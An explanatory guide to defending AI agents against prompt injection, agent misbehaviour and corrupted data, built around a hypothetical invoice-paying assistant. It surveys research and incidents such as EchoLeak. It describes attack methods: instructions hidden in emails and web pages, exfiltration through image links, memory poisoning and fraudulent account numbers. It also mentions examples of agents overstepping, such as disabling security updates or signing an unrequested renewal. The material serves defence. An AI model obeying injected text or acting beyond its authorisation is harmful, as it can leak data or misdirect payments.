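# How to secure AI systems against prompt injection, unsafe agent behaviour and corrupted data

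## What has to be protected, and why ordinary security is not enough

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can only produce text, but companies now connect such models to mailboxes, databases, web browsers and payment systems, through which they can act. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a hybrid of conventional software and AI models, with a language model that plans, a memory of earlier work, and tools that fetch information or change something. Securing an agent means protecting whatever those tools can reach. Three things can go wrong. Text from outside can redirect the agent towards somebody else's goal, which is called prompt injection. The agent can do damage even with no attacker present. The data behind its decisions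 can also be false, because someone made it up or altered it.

A hypothetical company's accounts department uses an invoice assistant. The assistant reads emails from suppliers, looks up the agreed terms in a store of contracts, keeps notes on suppliers it has dealt with before, and prepares payments. The company could lose money, the confidentiality of its contract prices, and the accuracy of the supplier records that next month's payments depend on.

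### How the assistant works

The company's developers have written a system prompt, a block of text that describes the job ("prepare a payment only if the invoice matches the contract") and lists the available tools. A clerk then types a request to prepare payments for this week's invoices. Ordinary software joins the two texts and sends them to the model.

The model returns a tool call, a structured request to fetch the new messages in the accounts mailbox. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the surrounding software fetches the emails, adds them to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The next tool call is for the first supplier's contract. The software adds the contract to the text, along with last month's notes. Eventually the model returns a tool call to prepare a payment of €4,200 to a particular bank account through the accounting system. The software adds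 the confirmation to the text, and the loop moves on to the next invoice.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in six steps: receive the prompts, optionally retrieve documents, optionally reason about a plan, generate a tool call, execute it, and return the result for another round. The paper also sorts the inputs by how far a designer can trust them. It treats the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. Retrieved documents and training data fall in between, because most researchers treat them as safe but some attacks come through them. At run time, the prompts, documents and tool results all enter the same context window.

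In a conventional invoice program, the developers fixed the sequence of steps, and an email supplies only the values for the fields. Unless a dishonest supplier exploits a bug, the worst they can do is supply wrong values. In an agent, as Kim and colleagues point out, the model chooses the steps while the system runs, based on the task and what it has read so far. The supplier's email therefore helps determine the next action.

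The company still needs passwords, encryption, malware scanners and access rules to keep outsiders out of the mailbox and the accounting system. But none of them stops a plain-text email sent from a genuine supplier's address to the mailbox meant for suppliers, containing a one-sentence instruction to the assistant. If the assistant acts on that instruction, it does so with its own valid credentials.

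### One sequence of text, and no boundary inside it

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) stress in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has only one embedding per token, so the word "pay" becomes the same numbers whether the developer or a supplier wrote it. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that all tokens then pass through the same attention mechanism (the step in which each position draws on the others), with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The model has to infer the difference from position, formatting and patterns learned in training. Developers help by adding markers around outside content, labels for who is speaking, and warnings, but these are also text in the same sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*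 (2026) calls them useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds its query by joining a fixed command to whatever the visitor typed into the name box. A visitor who types fragments of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run them. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the name separately. The database engine then never interprets the name as a command, whatever it contains.

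Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wanted the same arrangement for language models, with one parameter for the instruction and others for the data. One OpenAI model at the time already took "instruction" and "input" separately, but injection through the input still worked, presumably because the model combined the two internally. By April 2023, Willison had come to think the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on current architectures.

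The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, worries that people who know web security will expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training, marking and filtering try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not have.

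Can anyone prove that the hole will stay open? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to. Imagine a detector that sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector could reach is

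$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. With identical distributions the detector is tossing a coin. It reaches zero error only if there is no overlap at all, and instructions and data share too many words for that to hold at the input. A further step in the argument is that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content.

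The theorem is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, rather than derive it, for the deeper layers, where a token's representation already reflects its surroundings. They also rule out only a guarantee of perfect prevention, so the failure rate could still be low.

Zverev and colleagues tried to remove the overlap between instructions and data at the input. They applied a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so that the model could tell the two apart from the first layer onwards, and compared the results with those of the same models trained to rely on ordinary markers. On one benchmark of indirect injection, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on average. On another, it fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. These were small open models with no training against attacks, so the absolute rates are weak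 evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Still, a model that can tell data from instructions evidently sometimes follows instructions in the data anyway.

Labelling also cannot solve the problem that some of the material an agent reads is meant to make it act. A database can always refuse to treat a customer's name as a command, because a name never needs to be one, but an invoice is a request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user wanted a summary, but is doing its job if the user told it to do whatever the document requests. The invoice assistant faces this problem constantly. It is supposed to act on "payable within 30 days", but may or may not be supposed to act on "we have changed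 banks". The company needs the email to influence the payment only in certain ways, and the email's wording does not determine which.

*SoK* (2026), a systematic review of the field, reports broad agreement that prompt injection is in practice "not solvable, only containable". David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security jargon, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. For example, a supplier who cannot prepare payments in the company's accounting system can write to the assistant, which is able to prepare them. On this view, the designer should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct control of the assistant's tools, and then reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it could do. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model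 may be the wrong choice for the job.

Pant and colleagues' theorem does not apply to designs that enforce the separation by construction, including systems where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. Such a mechanism fits naturally into the loop just before ordinary software executes the call, because nothing happens in the accounting system until then.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

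On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, followed instructions in a text it was supposed to translate. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat" prompt injection.

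In Goodside's examples, the attacker and the user were the same person, typing straight into the application. This is direct prompt injection, and its victim is usually whoever built or runs the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the system will later fetch it and an innocent user sets it off. The attacker needs no account and no access. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read the page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also named email assistants as a target, since anyone can send an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it.

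For the invoice assistant, direct injection would have to come from a clerk, whereas indirect injection could come from anyone who knows the accounts mailbox address. Research has also moved towards indirect injection. Among the attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect injection and 17 concern direct injection.

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, and the confusion can cost a buyer money. Willison (2025) distinguished the two in a March 2024 entry of *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts. Jailbreaking tries to get past a model's safety training so that it produces something its maker forbids, such as instructions for making napalm. Prompt injection attacks an application, and depends on the application having combined trusted and untrusted text. The two overlap because some applications put their safety rules in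 the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and because jailbreaking techniques can help an injection past a defence. But a filter trained on jailbreaks may well block the napalm request and let through an email that asks for the latest sales figures, since asking for sales figures is not forbidden. The email is an attack because of who sent it and what the assistant is able to do.

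### When there is no attack to find

Prompt injection does not require an attacker. In June 2024 Willison described a chatbot that someone else had built on the documentation for Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, it searched the documentation, retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt requesting a gerbil persona, and began to answer as a witty gerbil. An agent can also do harm without any injected instruction, for instance by paying an invoice twice because the first confirmation was slow to arrive.

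False data is harder to notice because it need not look like an instruction. Kim and colleagues list it separately from injection and mention attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters. In the accounts department, this could be an invoice with the right logo and amount but the wrong account number. An assistant that takes account numbers from invoices would prepare a payment to a thief while following its system prompt, and a filter that looks for injected instructions would find none. Altered contracts would work in much the same way, as would data poisoning, which puts false information in a model's training data.

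Agent memory combines these problems. Chang and colleagues point out that once a malicious rule is in an agent's memory, the agent can treat it as trusted guidance in a later session, although it came from an untrusted source. Suppose an email in March gets the assistant to record a fraudulent bank account for a real supplier. In April that supplier sends a genuine invoice and the clerk makes the usual request. The assistant consults its notes and prepares the payment to the wrong account, even though every email it read that day was genuine.

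## Mapping where an attacker could reach the system

Before choosing defences, the company should work out which text can reach the assistant and what that text could make it do. It should list every source of text the assistant reads, every store of sensitive data it can open, and every action it can take with effects outside the conversation, then trace which sources can influence which actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, recommends following each path from low-trust text to a consequential effect and finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. An independent boundary is a control that still holds when the assistant is mistaken or manipulated, such as a payment limit in the accounting system. A warning in the system prompt doesn't count, because the model may fail to follow it.

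### The invoice assistant's map

The most obvious sources of outside text are supplier emails and their attachments. Outside text also appears in the contracts, because suppliers draft parts of them, and in the assistant's notes, which contain whatever the assistant took from earlier emails. Even a confirmation from the accounting system may include a supplier name or payment reference that someone outside the company typed.

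*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance. The sources of attack it covers include two that are easy to forget: the descriptions that come with third-party tools, where a malicious provider can hide instructions, and messages from other agents. Chu also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, so a filter on incoming email would not protect against a malicious tool description.

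An attacker can sometimes reach an agent without supplying any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw, found by the firm Manifold Security, that let any other extension in a user's browser trigger Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and have it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The list of sources should therefore include anything that can start a task.

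The sensitive stores are the contracts, the rest of the mailbox, the suppliers' bank details and the surrounding software's login credentials. The assistant can prepare a payment, write a note and show the clerk an answer. If the answer contains a link or an image, the clerk's browser may contact an outside server, and the address it requests can carry data.

A supplier's email can influence the amount and account number of a payment that day and, through the notes, a payment next month. How bad this is depends on what happens to a payment after the agent prepares it. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If a clerk properly checks every payment before releasing it, an injected email can at most produce a wrong draft. If the accounting system releases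 payments automatically on their due date, the same email can send money to a thief.

An approval step limits only the action it covers. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent does not stop the agent from reading sensitive records or disclosing them through another permitted route.

The map should also record which task the company has authorised. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent tries to renew a subscription to document-signing software that is about to lapse, so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. No attacker is involved, and a list of permitted vendors and amounts would not reveal the problem.

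### Two rules for a quick check

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent can follow it to fetch the private data and send it out. Any web request can carry the data, including one that loads an image.

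By June 2025 researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft against more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these cases, usually by closing the outward channel, which suggests that a company should check its outward channels first. But a vendor can only close channels in its own product. Willison was particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages users to combine tools from different makers. Each tool may be safe on its own, and the user may be the only person who knows that the combination has all three properties.

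Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

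"Change state" means altering something that lasts, such as a record or a bank balance. If a task needs all three in one session, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Yes: supplier emails | Yes: supplier emails |
| Something to protect | Yes: contract prices, the mailbox | Yes: the same, and the accounting system |
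| A way to cause harm | Unclear: it has no tool for sending email, but links or images in its answers might reach outside servers | Yes: it prepares payments and writes notes |
| Result for the invoice assistant | Open to data theft if any outward channel exists | Needs supervision |

The rules give different answers for the third row. A developer could close off links and images, conclude that the trifecta no longer applies, and still have an assistant that prepares payments to thieves. Microsoft (2025) warns that indirect injection can lead to unintended actions with the user's credentials as well as data theft, but the trifecta covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap and welcomed Meta's rule for closing it.

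Meta's rule also has a gap. Willison, posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw (2025), soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe". If an agent reads web pages and posts on the company's public site, an injection could make it publish something defamatory even though it has no secrets to leak. Adding an exception for this pair would fix the rule but remove the simplicity that made it attractive.

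Counting by session is also risky when an agent has a memory. A session where the agent read only contracts and its own notes would seem to lack property A, even if the notes held a false account number from an old email. Notes written after reading outside text therefore have to count as outside text.

Meta acknowledges that the rule also does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or milder results of injection such as misinformation in an answer. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if the user clicks through a warning without reading it.

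Meta describes ways to remove one of the three properties from an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The company's invoice assistant needs supplier emails to do its job and contracts to check them against, so the remaining option is to restrict payments, either by allowing them only to accounts the company has already verified or by having a person approve each one.

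### What six cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks of agents into five groups and illustrates each with a scenario. The Australian Signals Directorate published this joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

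Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. In the agencies' scenario, which closely resembles the invoice assistant, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

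Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up. For example, an agent might check its permissions only at start-up and keep relying on that result after circumstances have changed. Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in unintended ways, whether or not an attacker is involved. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. The agencies also put prompt injection and data poisoning in this group.

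Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. For example, one agent may invent a fact and a second may accept it, so the error spreads. Accountability risks arise when a company cannot trace an error to its source. If several agents handled the planning, lookup and execution of a wrong payment, and each kept only a partial log, the company may be unable to tell which one caused the error.

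The groups overlap. The procurement agent's problem, for example, starts with a compromised third-party tool, which could also be classed as a structural risk. The groups are still useful for checking the map because they cover questions that the trifecta and the Rule of Two leave out, such as whether the logs could be used to explain a wrong payment.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The invoice assistant's work is neither, because it reads confidential prices and prepares payments. The same is true of many agents already in use. The agencies open their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and CISA's announcement (2026) says they are increasingly part of "mission-critical environments". Neither source gives figures. Commercial products are moving in the same direction.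 Willison describes ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, as very powerful. Willison also notes that Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which the agent asks for permission less often, the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code.

The agencies do not follow the strict version of their advice either. They recommend that several agents and a human approve any high-stakes action, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in such actions. Their conclusion offers a more usable version, telling organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand step by step. The company could first have the assistant compare invoices with contracts and flag mismatches, and let it prepare payments only after seeing how it behaves. Even that first stage involves confidential prices, so it would be lower-risk but not "non-sensitive".

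### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-documented case in a widely used workplace product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs exploited this by sending an email containing instructions from outside the organisation. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material, and the instructions made it put sensitive data into a web address in its answer. The browser then requested the address without a click. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links, and a restriction on where the browser could load images from.

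EchoLeak shows why "display an answer" belongs on the list of actions. A team that listed only Copilot's tools for sending messages could have concluded that Copilot was unable to communicate with outsiders.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public vulnerability record, shows that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US standards agency NIST gave it 7.5. It also lists an official fix and no known exploitation. Microsoft applied the fix to its own service, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. Ravia's company, which sells protection against such attacks, presented EchoLeak as a breakthrough,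 but Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of a problem that had already affected a dozen products.

Researchers found EchoLeak before any criminal is known to have used it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections that people have actually planted on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 typical injection phrases, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million, hosted by just 285 sites. They also used two other search services to find more examples, though not to estimate prevalence, which brought the total to about 15,400.

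The largest group of these injections was meant to make AI systems produce garbage. Thousands more told the systems not to reuse a site's content or were meant to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. In the archive sample, about 80% of the injections came from the site's own operator, so much of this is a dispute between site operators and the people who scrape their sites.

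Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work, in 5,200 trials across 13 models and four ways of presenting a page. Compliance peaked at 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the presentation preserved the page's structure. However, the models were summarising web pages and most of the injections were crude, so the result is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve by targeting a particular agent with access to payments.

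Google ran a similar search in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It matched common phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, and then had people review them. It too found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. There were few attempts at theft and little sophistication. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could reflect a small number of pages.

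Ordinary businesses also use prompt injection. Microsoft identified more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicked a button, the prompt was designed to make their assistant remember the company as a trusted source. A supplier that did the same to the invoice assistant could get less scrutiny for its future invoices without stealing anything.

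Both web searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss an injection worded like normal correspondence, as the EchoLeak email was. They also covered only public web pages, not the accounts mailbox, where someone who wants the company's money would write.

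## Training the model to ignore injected instructions

A supplier's email can lead to a payment only through the model, so an obvious remedy is a model that can read instructions in outside text without following them. The company can try to achieve this by changing the prompt, which costs almost nothing, or by changing the model's parameters through further training. If it rents a model from a developer such as OpenAI, it mostly has to rely on the developer's training, but it can do its own if it runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. These methods can make failures rarer but can't eliminate them, because the model still reads its instructions and the outside text as one sequence.

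### Marking outside text and repeating the request

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of marking a document before the model reads it. Delimiting puts a symbol at the start and end. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the document in base64, a standard scheme that turns any data into letters and digits. Stronger models can read base64 directly. In each case the system prompt describes the mark and tells the model not to take instructions from the marked text.

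Hines and colleagues used 1,000 documents, each containing an injection that asked for a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, more than half of the attacks worked, and warning the model without marking the text barely helped. Delimiters halved the rate, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes when reading encoded text, so they recommended encoding only for stronger models. They advised against delimiters, since an attacker who learns the symbols can type them too. With datamarking, the developer can choose a character that ordinary text never contains and strip any copies from incoming emails.

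Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that marks inserted every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body help mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model. If so, the model hasn't really learned where the text came from. The team expected the defence to be weak in some languages.

Another simple measure is to repeat the clerk's request after each email or other tool result. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with delimiters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Five published attacks succeeded on an average of 33.3% of attacked tasks with no defence, 29.1% with delimiters and 17.1% with repetition. Repetition reduced utility by about one percentage point and delimiters by about four. The invoice assistant's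 developers should therefore repeat the request, and use datamarking if they mark the emails at all. However, these were fixed attacks, and a 17% success rate is still far too high for an assistant that can prepare payments unsupervised.

### Teaching the model who outranks whom

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier outputs and then tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system prompt sets up a car sales assistant and the customer asks for Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish. If the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way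 to proceed.

To teach the model to follow compatible instructions of different ranks, the researchers split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. They trained the model to give the response that the whole request would have produced. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To create examples of indirect injection, they started with ordinary web searches and had a second model insert instructions into the results, rewarding it whenever those instructions confused the first model. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the inserted instructions.

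With this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo became much harder to attack, even with jailbreaks, which the training data did not include. It also sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests.

Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction in web pages and other tool results was illegitimate. This assumption works for an assistant looking up a basketball score, but not for the invoice assistant, which has to act on some requests from suppliers.

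The training data that has replaced the 2024 data relies more on answers that a program can check. *IH-Challenge* (2026) uses four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Each instruction, starting with the highest-ranked, narrows the set of acceptable answers. Every task comes with a small program that grades the answer correctly whatever the lower-ranked messages contain, so an attacking model can keep writing new messages during training without making the grades unreliable. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) produces right and wrong answers by running the code for two competing text-processing instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises some violations more than others, with a tool result that overrides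 the platform's safety rules among the most heavily penalised.

### Separate channels and preference training

*StruQ* (2024) borrows more directly from the parameterised query. Ordinary software, called the front end, puts the instruction and the outside data in separate sections, with reserved tokens as separators. It removes those tokens from the data, so an email cannot contain a working separator. The developers then train the model on examples with instructions in both sections, where the correct answer follows only those in the instruction section. Unlike a database engine, the trained model can still follow instructions in the data by mistake.

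The training can also make the model less useful. *LTBD* (2026), which proposes learned separators in place of hand-chosen ones, tested StruQ-style training on four small models. The training cut attack success on one benchmark from 35–51% to 7–24%, but lowered answer-quality scores on another by four to seven points.

StruQ's training only makes the correct answer more likely. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a language model can produce so many texts that raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of another. They therefore used preference training, which teaches the model to prefer a good answer over a bad answer to the same input.

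Building the examples takes no human labelling. Suppose one item in a public training set asks for the total of an invoice, and another asks whether dinosaurs exist. The developers append the dinosaur question to the invoice. The invoice total is now the good answer, and "No, dinosaurs are extinct" is the bad one. Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

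Here $x$ is the input including the injection, $y_w$ is the good answer and $y_l$ is the bad one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model in training gives to $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The quantity $g(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales these changes, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

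Chen and colleagues tested two small models against attacks that use the model's parameters to search for effective text. The strongest attack succeeded against the two models 27% and 45% of the time after StruQ training, but 1% and 8% after SecAlign.

A later version, Meta-SecAlign, applied the method to larger models, but *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer adaptive attacks have succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. The SecPO team, which shares some members with SecAlign's, attributes part of the failure to the reference model. The loss discourages the trained model from moving too far from the reference model, which tends to obey the injection on an attacked input. Because the developers inserted the injection themselves, they still have the clean input. SecPO replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})$,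 the reference model's probability of giving the same answer without the injection. This puts more weight on the examples where the injection had influenced the reference model most.

*SecOPD* (2026) uses the clean input in a similar way. The model being trained answers the attacked input, and a frozen copy, given the clean input instead, scores each token of that answer.

### Generating the attacks during training

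SecPO also changes the attacks used in training. Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple injections prepared in advance, while SecPO uses adversarial training, in which developers attack the current model and train it on whatever works. For each training example, an attacking model proposes eight versions of an injection, the model in training responds to each, and a third model scores how far each response went towards the attacker's goal. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the developers train the model on the strongest injection found.

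This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with eight billion parameters. The team then reused the saved attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. With up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded on 81.3% of tasks against the original model, 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign's training and 8.8% after SecPO's. The model's performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. All of these runs repeated the user's request in the prompt as a defence, so the 8.8% reflects both that repetition and SecPO's training.

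Invoice fraud would probably look like part of the job, and some of the SecPO tests include attacks of this kind. In 481 cases from another benchmark, DTaP, the injection resembled the user's task, such as asking for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user wanted a diagnosis. Attacks succeeded in 58.8% of these cases against the original model and 12.3% after SecPO. However, Chen and colleagues assume that the software correctly labels untrusted text and that the model should never follow instructions in it. The invoice assistant's developers can satisfy the first assumption but not the second.

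### Why more attacks can give a weaker defence

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more successful attacks also produces better training data. They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an injection works. Against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks covering 68.75% of the tasks, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282 covering 33.39%.

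They then trained Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked it in three new ways, on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. They chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the original model. The most effective new attack succeeded 47.5% of the time after training on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

The team repeated the comparison with another model, Llama-8B, and another training method, in which the model imitates its own correct behaviour on clean inputs. The last column of the table gives the results for PIPETTE, the team's own attack tool.

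| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. But each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by more than two tasks only in the first row. The result is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't necessarily help, but it only weakly supports the claim that a bigger collection usually hurts.

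He and colleagues think the problem is repetition. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep collecting rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety only in wording, which RL-Hammer's attacking model achieved by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The larger collection may therefore have contained more copies of the same few tricks.

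To check, the team had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. They measured how well that list explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. PIPETTE adds a reward for unfamiliar strategies:

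$$r = s\,(1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is the degree to which known strategies explain it. Its score reached about 0.6.

PIPETTE's collections were the largest on both models and gave the strongest defence in every row, so large size did not itself weaken the defence. The team does not claim that limited variety is the whole explanation, and nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, sensibly suggests that when a vendor advertises thousands of successful test attacks, buyers ask how many were really the same attack.

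The training method also matters. Imitation training gave low attack success rates but made the models worse at ordinary work. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of clean tasks before training and 15.5% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. A model can learn to give up whenever a document contains something that looks like an order. This would be a problem in an accounts department, where most documents contain such text.

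PIPETTE's full training method tries to prevent this by teaching the model to check the latest tool result for instructions, and then to check that each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. It also gives feedback on individual tokens, so that the model can learn which part of a response went wrong. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of clean tasks, up from 61.9%. An attack search with up to 248 attempts per task succeeded on 5% of the 40 hard tasks against Qwen3.6-27B, down from 70%. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model already trained on the instruction hierarchy, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%.

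The model's second check allows outside text to supply details for an authorised goal. The invoice assistant needs this permission to read the amount from an invoice, but it also lets a thief supply a false account number. Paying the supplier is an authorised goal, and the false number contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

### Retraining attacker and defender in turn

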